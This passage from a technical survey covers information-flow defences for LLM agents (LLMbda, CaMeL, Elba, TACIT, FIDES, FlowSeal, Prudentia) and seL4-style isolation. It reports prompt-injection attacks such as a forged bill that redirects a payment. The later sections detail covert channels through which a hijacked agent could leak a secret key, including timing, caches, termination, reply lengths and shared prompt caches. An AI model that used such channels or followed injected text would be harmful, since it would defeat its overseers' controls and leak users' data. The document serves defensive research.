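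Secret data arrives in a container called `Classified`. The agent can apply a function to the contents only if the function has no capabilities, and the result stays in a container. The mail assistant could use such a function to have a local model summarise a secret contract, but code that tried to send the summary to a stranger wouldn't compile. TACIT compiles the agent's code in a restricted mode that bans features, such as unchecked type conversions, that could hide a capability from the compiler.

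Odersky and colleagues also treat the cloud model that runs the agent as a possible attacker, so in TACIT the model writes code that handles the secret but never receives the secret itself. The trusted computing base consists of the Scala compiler, TACIT's library, the runtime and, if the agent uses one, the local model that reads secrets. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) proves type safety in Lean for a formal model of this kind of capability tracking. The proof supports the type system's design but doesn't cover the compiler or TACIT's library.

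*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses Haskell for both the agent's code and the developer's code around it. Its system, first called TypeGuard, is now called Elba. Elba handles information flow with LIO, an existing Haskell library with its own soundness proofs. LIO keeps one label for each computation and checks it at run time, while the type checker ensures that the agent's code uses LIO for every action with outside effects.

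Their theorem is that any property the host language guarantees for all well-typed programs still holds when a model writes some of the code, if that code also passes the type checker. The proof is on paper, not machine-checked. It treats the model as a fixed function, as the first version of LLMbda did.

Zhou and colleagues compared Elba with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, using four models. With policies on, Elba completed 8 to 10 tasks and CaMeL 4 to 6. With policies off, Elba completed 14 to 18 and CaMeL 13 to 17. Elba took about three times as long, because its agent writes new code after reading data while CaMeL writes one program at the start.

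Both systems resisted all 105 combinations of task and injection, even with policies off. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran a harsher test in which they assumed every injection works. Whenever a model called by Elba received the benchmark's attack text, they replaced the model's task with that text.

| Elba, injections forced to work | Attacks resisted, of 735 | Tasks completed, of 735 |
|---|---|---|
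| Policies off, range over four models | 425 to 621 | 494 to 558 |
| Policies on, range over four models | 735 | 294 to 351 |

This test starts from the same assumption as seL4's threat model, and it isolates the effect of the checks much better than the banking results do. It also shows a drawback of the policies, which blocked a good deal of legitimate work along with the attacks.

Garby and colleagues report that TACIT resisted all but one of 1,926 attacks across AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, and attribute the exception to the benchmark's scoring. These figures don't support a ranking of the three systems, because the tasks, models, attacks and number of repetitions all differ. The designs differ too, since TACIT and Elba let the agent read untrusted data before it writes more code and so lack the protection of a fixed plan.

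### LLMbda's theorem and seL4's

Both theorems are forms of noninterference that hold for programs nobody has inspected. They differ in what they cover:

| | seL4 | LLMbda |
|---|---|---|
| Quantified over | all programs in the partitions, all pairs of reachable states, any number of steps | all programs in the language, all models that the definition can describe, all observer levels |
| Trusted | hardware, boot and assembly code, the initial configuration and, on some processors, the compiler | Lean and the system it runs on, the labels on sources, the checks in tools, the model server |
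| Observable | the contents of a partition, including memory and registers, but not timing | the final result and conversation, but not timing or whether the run finishes |
| Code covered | 8,830 lines of C | the interpreter, and through it every agent written in LLMbda |

LLMbda's guarantee is much finer-grained than seL4's. It can track one field of an email through a program, while seL4's applies only to the whole partition that holds the mailbox. But seL4's guarantee covers programs in any language, including a complete copy of Linux, while LLMbda's covers only programs that its interpreter runs. The theorem would not cover an agent that could also open a shell outside the interpreter.

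An seL4 partition whose only route out is a gateway would at least confine such a shell, but someone would still have to prove that the tools' labels match the kernel's flow policy.

LLMbda requires more trust in the model server than the table suggests. The theorem assumes that a reply depends only on the conversation. If the server remembered text from a discarded fork and used it in a later reply, information would pass between conversations that the labels treat as separate. The definition also doesn't count the server as an observer. A program that sends the key to its conversation gives it to whoever runs the model, and the theorem does not rule this out unless the program checks the label first. TACIT's threat model covers that case.

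Another limitation Garby and colleagues name is that their model puts all tools and data sources inside the program. For the banking tests, Python code copied the accounts and files into an LLMbda program, where the tools were functions that returned a changed copy of this data. After the run, the Python code wrote the final version back. This works in a benchmark because nothing else changes the bank's data during the run.

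A mail assistant receives new messages while it works and can't take back those it has sent. In the formal model, a run that a check stops has no result. A real assistant might have sent two messages by then, and where it stopped could depend on the key. Garby and colleagues think adding external tools to the calculus would be fairly easy but would make the theory more complicated.

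## Releases the policy permits

A mail assistant is of little use if it can never send private data out or act on anything a stranger writes. Its policy therefore needs a trusted intermediary, a component that can pass data between parties that are not allowed to communicate directly. In the seL4 design this is the gateway, and in an agent framework it is the code that relabels data. The theorems about seL4 and LLMbda do not cover whether such a component releases the right data.

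### Guards between partitions

Engineers who build on separation kernels keep the intermediary small and check it separately. In an architecture called Multiple Independent Levels of Security (MILS), data crosses from one security domain to another only through a monitor. The monitor may be a guard that checks each message against a rule, a downgrader that relabels data, or an encryption device. MILS requires four properties of a monitor:

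- Non-bypassable: components have no other path around it, including through lower-level mechanisms.
- Evaluatable: it is small and simple enough for evaluators to examine as closely as its role demands.
- Always invoked: it checks every message, not just the first.
- Tamperproof: other components cannot change its code, configuration or data.

A separation kernel such as seL4 can supply the first and last of these, at least for the channels its proof models. The gateway's own code must check every message, and whether anyone can evaluate that code depends on what it has to decide.

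A guard for calendar replies could let through only a meeting number and the word "accept" or "decline", and a reviewer could read the whole program in an afternoon. A guard for ordinary mail can easily check the recipient against a list, but it can't tell whether a paragraph about the budget also encodes the key. Searching the text for the key catches only simple copies. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) include such a search in their defence for agents. It looks for registered secrets in a fixed set of encodings, and they acknowledge that paraphrasing, translating or splitting a secret gets past it.

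### When a model makes the choice

Developers may want to use a language model as the guard because it can judge free text. The model might then choose the content, recipient or moment of release, and injected text that reaches it can influence that choice. The kernel would still enforce the route correctly, even if the guard followed the injected instructions.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that uses the prompt to tell the agent to verify a requester's identity and obtain consent before disclosing anything. The agent leaked 1.9% to 3.0% of the sensitive items under the attacks known when the defence was designed, and 43.8% to 75.6% under three new attacks. The new attacks, none of which used prompt injection, kept the model from recognising that someone was asking it to disclose information, so it never began the checks.

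In Shim and colleagues' system, FlowSeal, ordinary code decides when to start a check, instead of the model. The code intercepts every call that writes or shares data, using labels based on where each record came from. A model still judges, in a separate context, whether the outgoing text reveals a protected record, and the agent can't skip this check. Across their tests, FlowSeal leaked at most 3.3% of the items and completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. In a test with live Gmail and Notion accounts, one attack extracted 34.7% of the items from an agent with an existing model-based checker and none from an agent with FlowSeal.

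The separate context is a clear improvement, but the attacker may still have influenced some of the text under review. Shim and colleagues also exclude prompt injection from their threat model. The final decision still comes from a learned model, so the low leak rates are experimental results and don't guarantee an upper limit on leakage.

It also becomes harder to evaluate such a component in advance, as MILS requires. Li, Wang and colleagues give the example of an add-on skill whose code always sends an email with whatever body the model supplies. The model composes the body by following a written description, which can call for a fixed template or for a password to be copied in, with no change to the code or interface.

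They prove that if a review method gives both versions the same verdict, and an attacker can make the bad one leak, then no sound review can exempt either version from checks at run time. The theorem does not apply when the review can tell the versions apart, for instance because the code fixes the message. A review can usually tell versions of a MILS guard apart, because the guard's code determines all its behaviour.

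*PACE* checks each call just before it runs, when the actual recipient and text are known. It derives limits on resources, arguments and spending from the user's own request, which untrusted text can't change. On eight benchmarks, it had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. The tested configuration could restore calls that one of its checks had blocked. The certified version doesn't allow this, so the theorems don't fully cover the tested system.

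### Conditions on relabelling

Declassification and endorsement break noninterference on purpose. Researchers have looked for conditions that still limit what an attacker can gain from them.

Robust declassification requires that an attacker have no influence over what a program releases or whether it releases anything. Suppose s₁ and s₂ are two possible secrets, a₁ and a₂ are two attacks, and out(s, a) is what the attacker sees. Leaving out some technical conditions, the requirement is

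out(s₁, a₁) = out(s₂, a₁) ⟺ out(s₁, a₂) = out(s₂, a₂)

This property requires that if one attack can't distinguish two secrets, no other attack can distinguish them either. It compares four runs of a program, one for each combination of attack and secret, while noninterference compares only two.

Suppose the mail assistant sends a stranger any file the stranger's message names. The assistant violates the condition because the stranger's choice of file, such as the lunch menu or the key file, determines whether the stranger learns nothing about the key or all of it. If only the user picks the file and the recipient, the assistant satisfies the condition because every message the stranger could write has the same effect.

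Costa and colleagues note that their integrity rule, used without the confidentiality rule, is a form of robust declassification. The assistant may then send the contract to someone who is not on the contract's list of permitted readers, provided that only trusted text influenced the call. Costa and colleagues assume that such a release is intentional. This assumption is reasonable for defending against outsiders, but a model can also pick the wrong file without any attack.

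Endorsement can undermine this condition. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) gives the example of a password checker that takes a guess from an untrusted user, endorses it, compares it with the password and declassifies the result. Type systems at the time accepted this program. But faulty or malicious code elsewhere could pass the password itself as the guess, and someone who didn't know the password could then log in.

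It is a mistake to endorse a value as if the user had supplied it when it contains information the user couldn't have had. Cecchetti and colleagues forbid this with a condition called transparent endorsement, which lets a program endorse data only if whoever provided the data could have read everything that went into it. Together with robust declassification, this condition gives nonmalleable information flow.

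The same mistake is easy to make with a model. If the context contains both the key and a stranger's message, the reply is secret and untrusted. A program that endorses the reply makes it trusted, and it may then pass a check for robust declassification and be released. Transparent endorsement prevents this by rejecting the endorsement, because the stranger could not read the key. *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021), an earlier design in the same line of work, has this gap because its version of robust declassification does not cover programs that endorse and then declassify values an attacker may have influenced.

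In November 2026, Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, gave a simpler definition. They use a sealed-bid auction in which Bob can't read Alice's bid but can submit "Alice's bid plus one". Changing untrusted data as a function of data one can't see is called mauling. A program p has nonmalleable information flow if, for every attacker A who can maul, there is an attacker B who can't, such that

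⟦p | A⟧ ≈ ⟦p | B⟧

where ⟦p | A⟧ is the program's behaviour under A's attack, including what A learns. The ability to maul then gives an attacker no advantage.

Kanniwadi and Myers also prove, for a small language with a suitable type system, that a reviewer need only consider attackers who interact with the relabelling steps. The proof checker Rocq verified their results. The proof supports the common practice of auditing only those steps, but it assumes that the steps are available to audit, and in an agent, a model may write new ones during the run.

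### What endorsement can't do in LLMbda

LLMbda lets programs, including those written by a model, endorse data. Its `endorse` operation can change only the integrity half of a label, so an endorsed password is trusted but still secret. Endorsed data also can't be more trusted than the decision to run the code, so if a stranger's message leads a model to generate code, endorsements in that code have no effect.

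Garby and colleagues prove that LLMbda's noninterference theorem still holds when programs use endorsement, for every observer who ignores integrity labels. No untrusted input or sequence of endorsements can therefore weaken secrecy, though the theorem still makes an exception for runs that don't finish. The proof treats the secrecy and integrity halves of the label alike, so swapping them would give a declassification operation that leaves integrity intact.

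Suppose the planner endorses an address from the mail that turns out to be the stranger's. The contract's permitted readers are still only the user and the lawyer, so a mail tool that checks readers will block the email. A tool that checks only integrity will send it, and one of the paper's own example tools accepts a secret subject and body as long as both are trusted. The theorem guarantees that the label is correct, but the tool's author has to make the tool check it.

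Repeated endorsement can still damage integrity. If one endorsement makes a stranger's text trusted before it reaches the planner, the code the planner writes in response also runs as trusted, and its own endorsements take full effect. Garby and colleagues suggest marking everything a program endorses and refusing to endorse marked data again. The existing theorems still hold under this restriction, but the researchers have not yet found a precise definition of what it guarantees.

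### Counting the bits

A policy can also limit relabelling to values from a small set. A choice among n values carries at most log₂ n bits, which limits how much a stranger can influence the agent when the value is endorsed, and how much an outsider can learn from the agent when the value is declassified.

In FIDES, Costa and colleagues order the types in their labels by how much they can carry:

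Boolean ⊑ a choice from a fixed list ⊑ text

A policy can block untrusted text from influencing an important tool call but allow an untrusted Boolean to do so, because the Boolean gives an attacker at most one bit of control over the call. One bit is too small to hold an instruction such as "send me the key", but it can still do harm if the agent plans to pay an invoice when the answer is yes. Limiting the number of bits only limits how many outcomes an attacker can choose between, so the developer has to make sure that every one of those outcomes is acceptable.

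The types don't track how many values a context has accumulated, because joining a label with itself gives the same label. A context that holds 128 untrusted Booleans still has the type Boolean. A policy that used the same exception to release secret Booleans could therefore release the whole key one bit at a time, unless something else limited the number of releases.

LLMbda can enforce a fixed list with a small wrapper around `endorse`. In Garby and colleagues' example, a quarantined model sorts an email into one of several categories, and the agent uses the category as the subject of its reply. The wrapper endorses the value before checking whether it is on the list, because a decision based on an untrusted value would make the endorsement ineffective. If the value is not on the list, the wrapper returns the original, which is still untrusted. Garby and colleagues leave a formal proof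 of the log₂ n limit to future work.

Leakage adds up over a secret's lifetime. An agent that picks each reply from eight fixed options can leak 3 bits per reply, and so a full 128-bit key in 43 replies. A policy that limits the bits leaked per release therefore also needs to limit the number of releases.

*L3M* (2026), a design for agents that extend themselves, includes a proposal to keep such totals for each label. Its bound is

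leak ≤ min(data in, data out)

where "data in" is the amount of secret data the agent has received, and "data out" is everything the agent has sent since. The program must take the minimum once, over the accumulated totals. The reason is easy to see with the 16-byte key:

| | Data in | Data out | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request: read the key | 16 bytes | 0 | 0 |
| Second request: send a message | 0 | 16 bytes | 0 |
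| Both requests together | 16 bytes | 16 bytes | 16 bytes |

A minimum for each request would report no leak, even if the message was the key.

The bound also requires the meter to cover every channel, which a separation kernel could help ensure. The meter counts how much a message could reveal, so harmless messages use up the budget too. A twenty-sentence summary with two acceptable wordings for each sentence could carry 20 bits about the key, whether or not the model hides anything in it. Counting the summary's full length instead would use far more of the budget.

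*Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) shows how quickly a practical budget becomes too large to guarantee anything. In its system, a local model reads a private document, a cloud model helps write the answer, and a ledger limits how much the answer can depend on the document. This dependence is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The test document contained a code with a million possible values, which holds about 13.8 nats of information.

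Without a budget, the system revealed the code in 46 of the 48 sessions in which it was asked for it. With the stricter of two methods for combining the models, it never revealed the code at a budget of 4 or 16 nats. But only the 4-nat budget came with a guarantee, because the whole code contains less than 16 nats. In a separate measurement, a typical answer used 10 nats, and a third of the answers used more than 16. A budget that allows most useful answers can therefore be too loose to protect a short secret.

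### The altered bill

Two attacks succeeded against Randori, the LLMbda agent, in 1,296 attacked runs. Counting can't help with either, because account numbers and payment amounts don't come from a short list. In both attacks, every component worked as designed. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but an attacker had replaced the contents with a different payment request. The planner, which had not seen the file, wrote a program that endorsed the payment details and passed them to the payment tool, which sent the money to the attacker.

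Both successes came from the same attack on the same task with GPT-5.2, a combination that succeeded in two of its three runs. So the overall rate of 0.15% is a poor measure of the risk to a user who often asks an agent to pay bills.

Without endorsement, LLMbda blocks the attack, but it also blocks payment of the genuine bill. Garby and colleagues conclude that the decision to trust the file comes from the user, who delegated it by asking the agent to follow the file. The `endorse` operation only records that decision.

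Garby and colleagues also compare the remaining cases from four systems. Two attacks succeeded in CaMeL's evaluation. One was the same kind of payment, which CaMeL's developers place outside their threat model. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark counted the attack as successful because the answer contained the attacker's text. TACIT's only failure had the same cause as the hotel case, and FIDES's developers discounted the hotel case along with others. Garby and colleagues see this agreement as evidence of a limit on what information-flow defences can do.

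Only two of the four systems had trouble with the payment, and the quoted reviews are mostly a problem of scoring, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it first appears, but the argument doesn't depend on it. As with genuine and forged invoices in SPA, the two bills have the same labels, and here they also lead to the same tool call. A rule based only on labels and calls therefore can't allow one and block the other, though a rule with more information might, for example by allowing payments only to accounts the user has paid before.

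If a user asks a mail assistant to send their lawyer whatever confidential documents the lawyer's latest letter requests, anyone who can alter the letter can choose the documents. A check on permitted readers would stop the assistant from sending them to a stranger, but not from sending the lawyer documents she hadn't requested.

### Asking the user

Zhou and colleagues, whose agents write type-checked Haskell code, suggest asking the user to confirm calls that no general policy could safely allow. The user then becomes the trusted intermediary. This can work if the questions are rare and the user can answer them.

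Label checks can make approval requests much rarer. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) counted how often agents would need approval on AgentDojo in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. Their agent, Prudentia, extends FIDES by telling the main model the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. The table gives results with the model o3-mini. The second column shows the total number of approvals across all successfully completed tasks, averaged over five runs of the benchmark.

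| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Asks only when a label check fails | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES 36.8, though FIDES completed slightly more tasks when approvals were unlimited, 75.7% against 73.2%.

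Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse data instead of approving individual calls. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once rather than give ten approvals. This is riskier, because a user who overlooks an injection in the email has approved everything that follows from it. Prudentia has no equivalent for declassification. Kolluri and colleagues reason that whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation, so the user should see each call that would send private data out.

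These measurements assume that users approve legitimate calls and stop malicious ones, but studies of real users suggest otherwise. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved between 40.3% and 66.8% of the requests they saw for actions beyond the task they had given an agent, depending on the permission system. People who had written their own policies had the highest approval rate, but they saw only the actions their policies referred to them, so the rates aren't directly comparable. In the study's initial sample, people with their own policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach in total than people who only answered prompts.

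Frequent questions also wear people out, as Zhong and colleagues warned. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the actions were approved automatically, a setting some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide, for example because it showed a command without its effects. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or habit rather than growing trust. A system that learned its permissions from past approvals could therefore learn from approvals given without attention.

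Fewer and better prompts should help. In Prudentia, ordinary code decides when to prompt the user, so an attacker can't persuade the model to skip the prompt. Kolluri and colleagues leave the prompt's design to future work but suggest showing the data's labels and origin. On seL4, the gateway would also have to display the prompt and read the answer itself, because if the assistant did this, a hijacked model could show the manager's address while sending the message to the stranger.

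Even a good confirmation prompt might not have stopped the two payments. It would have shown the amount and account number from the altered bill, and the user would have had to know what the real bill said to notice the change.

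## Timing, termination and shared hardware

Policies, gateways and approval prompts control only the routes that their designers know about. A program can also reveal information through side effects, such as how long an operation takes. When a program does this on purpose, the side effect is a covert channel. A noninterference theorem compares only the outputs in its model, so it could remain true even if a program leaked the whole key through a channel missing from the model.

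The seL4 proof covers storage channels but not timing channels, because its model leaves out caches and instruction timing, and its clock advances only in timer ticks. The seL4 Foundation calls this a standard situation and writes that information-flow proofs "can never be absolute". Murray and colleagues argue that nobody can fully rule out timing channels on modern commodity hardware. They expect that designers can at best reduce the channels' capacity to suit the risk.

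### A late start for the next partition

In seL4, a timer interrupt ends each partition's fixed slice of time, but the kernel ignores interrupts while it handles a system call, apart from occasional checks during long ones. If a program makes a call just before its slice ends, the next partition starts late. A program in that partition with an accurate clock can measure the delay.

Suppose the assistant and the network partition take turns, each for 10 milliseconds. A hijacked assistant could delay the switch to signal a 1 and let it happen on time to signal a 0. If the network partition read every delay correctly, it would receive one bit every 20 milliseconds and the 128-bit key in about 2.6 seconds. The proof doesn't cover this channel because its model assumes that every switch happens exactly at the tick.

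Murray and colleagues describe two remedies. The first is to forbid system calls inside partitions after start-up, as traditional separation kernels do. This would greatly shrink the channel, but partitions would lose services such as memory allocation. The second is for the kernel, in that configuration, to also refuse all requests near the end of a time slice, which could close the channel completely. Developers would need a reliable upper limit on how long the kernel can take to know when it should start refusing. According to the seL4 Foundation's 2026 summit abstracts, Gernot Heiser's group is re-establishing that analysis for a newer 64-bit version of seL4 on RISC-V.

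A partition with no way to tell the time can't measure such delays, so the theorem covers much more of what it can learn. That doesn't help with the network partition, because people outside can time its packets.

### Time protection

Murray and colleagues also said that shared caches were certainly a timing channel in seL4 in 2013. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. If one partition's work pushes a second partition's data out of the cache, the second partition's next access to that data is slower. The second partition can then work out which part of the cache the first one used.

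An operating system can prevent this with time protection, which Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, traces to a 2019 paper by Qian Ge, Gernot Heiser and colleagues. It treats different parts of the hardware differently:

- The kernel divides the caches outside the processor core, so that each partition has its own share. One method, cache colouring, gives partitions memory pages that map to different parts of the cache.
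- At each switch, the kernel flushes the state inside the core, including the innermost cache, by overwriting it with fixed content.
- The kernel then waits until a fixed time has passed before it starts the next partition. Without this padding, the length of the flush could reveal how much the previous partition had left behind.

The padding would also hide a late start if the kernel measured the wait from the scheduled tick and made it long enough to cover the slowest system call and the flush.

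Ge and colleagues built time protection into seL4 and tested it on Arm and x86 processors. Researchers later ported it to a RISC-V processor with added hardware support. Software alone is not enough, because the kernel can flush only the processor state that it can access. The planned proof therefore depends on what Sison calls a hardware–software contract and will hold only for chips that satisfy it.

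Sison's group at UNSW Sydney had not finished the proof by July 2026:

| Part of the work | State in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Formal definition of time protection for operating-system kernels | published in 2023 |
| Proof for seL4's abstract specification, with no communication between partitions | in progress |
| Extension of that proof to the C code | unfinished |
| One-way communication without a timing channel backwards | implemented on an experimental RISC-V system, with padding still being added |
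| Proof for one-way communication | planned |

The unfinished proof for the specification must show that the kernel's references to objects never point outside a fixed set of addresses. Otherwise the kernel could touch another partition's part of the cache and change that partition's timing. An earlier approach kept breaking seL4's existing correctness proofs. According to the summit abstracts, the group has since changed its method and removed the main cause of this problem.

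### One-way pages that work both ways

Complete isolation is the easier case, but the mail assistant needs at least one channel, such as the page the network partition uses to pass it incoming mail. The seL4 theorem guarantees that the assistant can't write anything back through that page.

But both partitions use the same memory, so parts of the page can end up in a cache they share. When the assistant reads the page, it can push other parts of the page out of the cache. The network partition can then time its own accesses to learn what the assistant read. A hijacked assistant could therefore send the key to the network partition through a page it is only allowed to read.

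To stop this, the kernel must flush the shared page's data from the outer cache without emptying the rest of the cache. Sison reports on a 2025 thesis by Varun Sethu that compared three workarounds for existing hardware. Copying the data between separate pages is slow, and reserving part of the cache for shared pages wastes space. The third method loads other data to push the shared page out of the cache, but it still leaks, and verifying it would require a model of how the cache chooses what to discard.

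The group now uses a cache that the kernel can partition at runtime and flush one partition at a time. This works on Cheshire, an experimental RISC-V system. Someone who builds the mail assistant on an ordinary Arm board can't rely on that hardware.

### Whether a program finishes

An agent program can leak data to an observer who has no precise clock. LLMbda's theorem does not cover what an observer learns from whether a run finishes, and a blocked tool call can end a run. If a stranger can tell only whether a reply arrived, each run reveals at most one bit, so leaking the 128-bit key takes at least 128 runs.

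Repeating a run doesn't always reveal more. If a program hangs whenever the key is zero, each run reveals only whether the key is zero. Birgisson and Sabelfeld's *Multi-run security* examines programs that also take input from the attacker. If that input selects which bit of the secret decides whether the program hangs, the attacker can learn the whole secret in one run per bit.

In a test, a program leaked about one bit per second on an ordinary desktop computer, even though Jif, a tool for checking information flow in Java code, had certified it as secure. At that rate, a 128-bit key would leak in a little over two minutes.

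Birgisson and Sabelfeld's remedy still lets secrets affect whether a program finishes, but not in combination with data the attacker controls. Their type system enforces this rule and limits the leak through termination to one bit over any number of runs. The rule would be hard to apply to a mail assistant, because strangers supply much of what it reads. The assistant would break the rule if it compared something in a stranger's message with a private file and stopped when they matched.

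A single run can also leak more than one bit if the program sends messages along the way, because an observer can see where it stopped. In *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, Askarov, Hunt and colleagues describe a program that counts upwards in public and hangs when it reaches the secret number. Jif and two similar tools accepted such programs. A run with up to t messages has at most t + 1 possible stopping points, so it can reveal at most log₂(t + 1) bits. With 1,000 messages that is about 10 bits, so the key could leak in as few as 13 runs.

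For one run, Askarov and colleagues prove that an attacker can do no better than this kind of search. If the secret is a random number of N bits, the chance of guessing it after t messages is at most

(t + 1) / 2^N

After a million messages, the chance that an attacker has learned the 128-bit key is about 3 × 10⁻³³. Shorter secrets are much less safe. In one test, a program leaked a 32-bit number in under 6 seconds, and the estimate for a credit card number was 18½ days. A yes-or-no secret, such as the answer to a takeover bid, could leak with the first message.

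Bay and Askarov, in *Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification*, note that tolerating such leaks makes sense for code trusted not to exploit them aggressively, while untrusted code needs the stricter property. Code that a model writes after reading a stranger's message is untrusted in this sense. A plan the model writes from the user's request alone deserves more trust, although the model could still make mistakes.

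### CaMeL's retry loop

In CaMeL, a secret can determine whether the policy blocks a plan, so the outcome can leak one bit. Garby and colleagues regard a leak of that size as unremarkable, since most systems that track information flow tolerate at least one bit per run. But CaMeL's retry loop runs outside the interpreter that tracks labels and can keep starting new attempts, so leaking one bit per attempt could eventually reveal the whole secret.

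Garby and colleagues base this finding on CaMeL's design and give no leakage rate. An outside attacker would need some influence over the plans to exploit the loop. Censoring the error messages doesn't close the channel, because a new attempt still reveals that the last one failed. A limit of ten attempts per request would cap this leak at 10 bits per request.

Randori avoids this by retrying only on invented data. But if an assistant started a new run for every incoming message, a stranger could still cause one run for each message the mailbox accepted.

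### Patterns in encrypted traffic

An agent that uses a remote model also exposes information over its connection to the provider. Encryption hides the text but reveals its length, because the encrypted data is longer than the original by a fixed amount. Most services stream tokens as the model produces them, so someone watching the connection sees a sequence of packet sizes and delays that depends on the reply.

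In 2024, Cloudflare fixed an earlier leak of this kind after researchers at Ben-Gurion University used token lengths to reconstruct likely replies. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) asked whether an observer could recognise a conversation's topic even when a service sends several tokens together. They tested 28 models from major providers with 100 phrasings of a question about whether money laundering is legal. Each model answered every phrasing 100 times, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. McDonald and Bar Or recorded the encrypted replies, trained classifiers to recognise the topic, and tested them on new phrasings.

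The classifiers' scores are areas under the precision–recall curve, where 100% is perfect and about 50% is chance. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. Packet sizes alone were usually enough to classify the traffic. Amazon's two models were among the hardest to classify, at 71% and 78%.

McDonald and Bar Or also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic. For the same 17 models, they projected that an observer could find a fifth of these conversations with no false alarms. Their test was too small to establish this. Even if it had included all 11,716 unrelated questions, one false alarm would have cut the projected share of alarms that were correct from 100% to about 19%. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projection conservatively, but their classifiers improved with more data, and a real observer could collect much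 more.

They tested three countermeasures on GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was both highly vulnerable and hard to protect. They tested random padding on live traffic and simulated the other two on recorded traffic.

| Countermeasure | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Add random text to each piece of the reply | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Add dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

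McDonald and Bar Or found that sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the other models they tried. The dummy packets doubled or tripled the traffic. They think random padding probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques, though better classifiers could change that.

The researchers began notifying providers of the attack in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had deployed fixes by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Some other providers declined to act, and some never replied. The 28-model results predate the fixes. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no sign that anyone had used the attack outside research.

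For the mail assistant, an internet provider might therefore learn that the user is discussing a takeover. The study did not try to recover a random key, which is a very different task from recognising a topic.

### Shared prompt caches

Model servers save time by keeping work from earlier prompts. With prefix caching, a server reuses its calculations when a new prompt begins with the same text as an old one. With semantic caching, it can reuse results when a new prompt is similar in meaning to an old one. A reply that draws on the cache arrives noticeably faster.

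If customers share a cache, this speed difference can reveal what others have asked. McDonald and Bar Or describe work by Zheng and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that someone using the same server could infer other users' prompts from response times. This attacker has to send queries, unlike the observer in the traffic study. McDonald and Bar Or added random spaces to their test questions to keep caching from affecting their measurements.

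A provider could close this timing channel between customers by giving each one a separate cache, much as time protection divides a processor's cache. It would then have to process the same text again for each customer who sent it. Even with separate caches, strangers could learn about a user's private data by timing an agent's replies if the agent processed their messages and that data through the same account.

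### Channels an agent could use on purpose

In the traffic study, nobody was trying to send a signal. Injected text could make an agent try, because it can influence what the model writes, how long the replies are and which tools the agent calls. How much control this gives the attacker depends on the channel:

| Channel | What a hijacked agent would need | Evidence on capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Late partition switch | a way to run code that times its system calls | no general figure; depends on the schedule, the clock and the noise |
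| Processor caches | a way to run code that controls its memory use | depends on the hardware and on time protection |
| Whether a run finishes | influence over a decision that also depends on the secret | at most one bit per run, or log₂(t + 1) with t messages; about one bit per second in a test |
| CaMeL's retry loop | influence over the plans | up to one bit per attempt, with no measured speed |
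| Encrypted traffic | influence over the length or timing of replies | measured only passively, as topic recognition, so no figure in bits |
| Shared prompt cache | influence over what enters the cache, and an accomplice who can query it | shown for ordinary users' prompts, not for deliberate signalling |

A coding agent with a shell could run a program written to exploit the first two channels. A mail assistant with three fixed tools has much coarser control, but it can still vary the length of its replies. Two distinguishable lengths would be enough to carry one bit per reply.

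The providers' fixes may work less well against deliberate signals. Random padding obscures the small differences between ordinary replies, but a hijacked agent could use large differences or repeat a signal until the randomness averaged out. McDonald and Bar Or note that sending packets of equal size at a fixed rate gives strong protection but greatly increases bandwidth use and delay. This would also hide deliberate patterns, as long as the service kept sending at the same rate when the model was producing no output.
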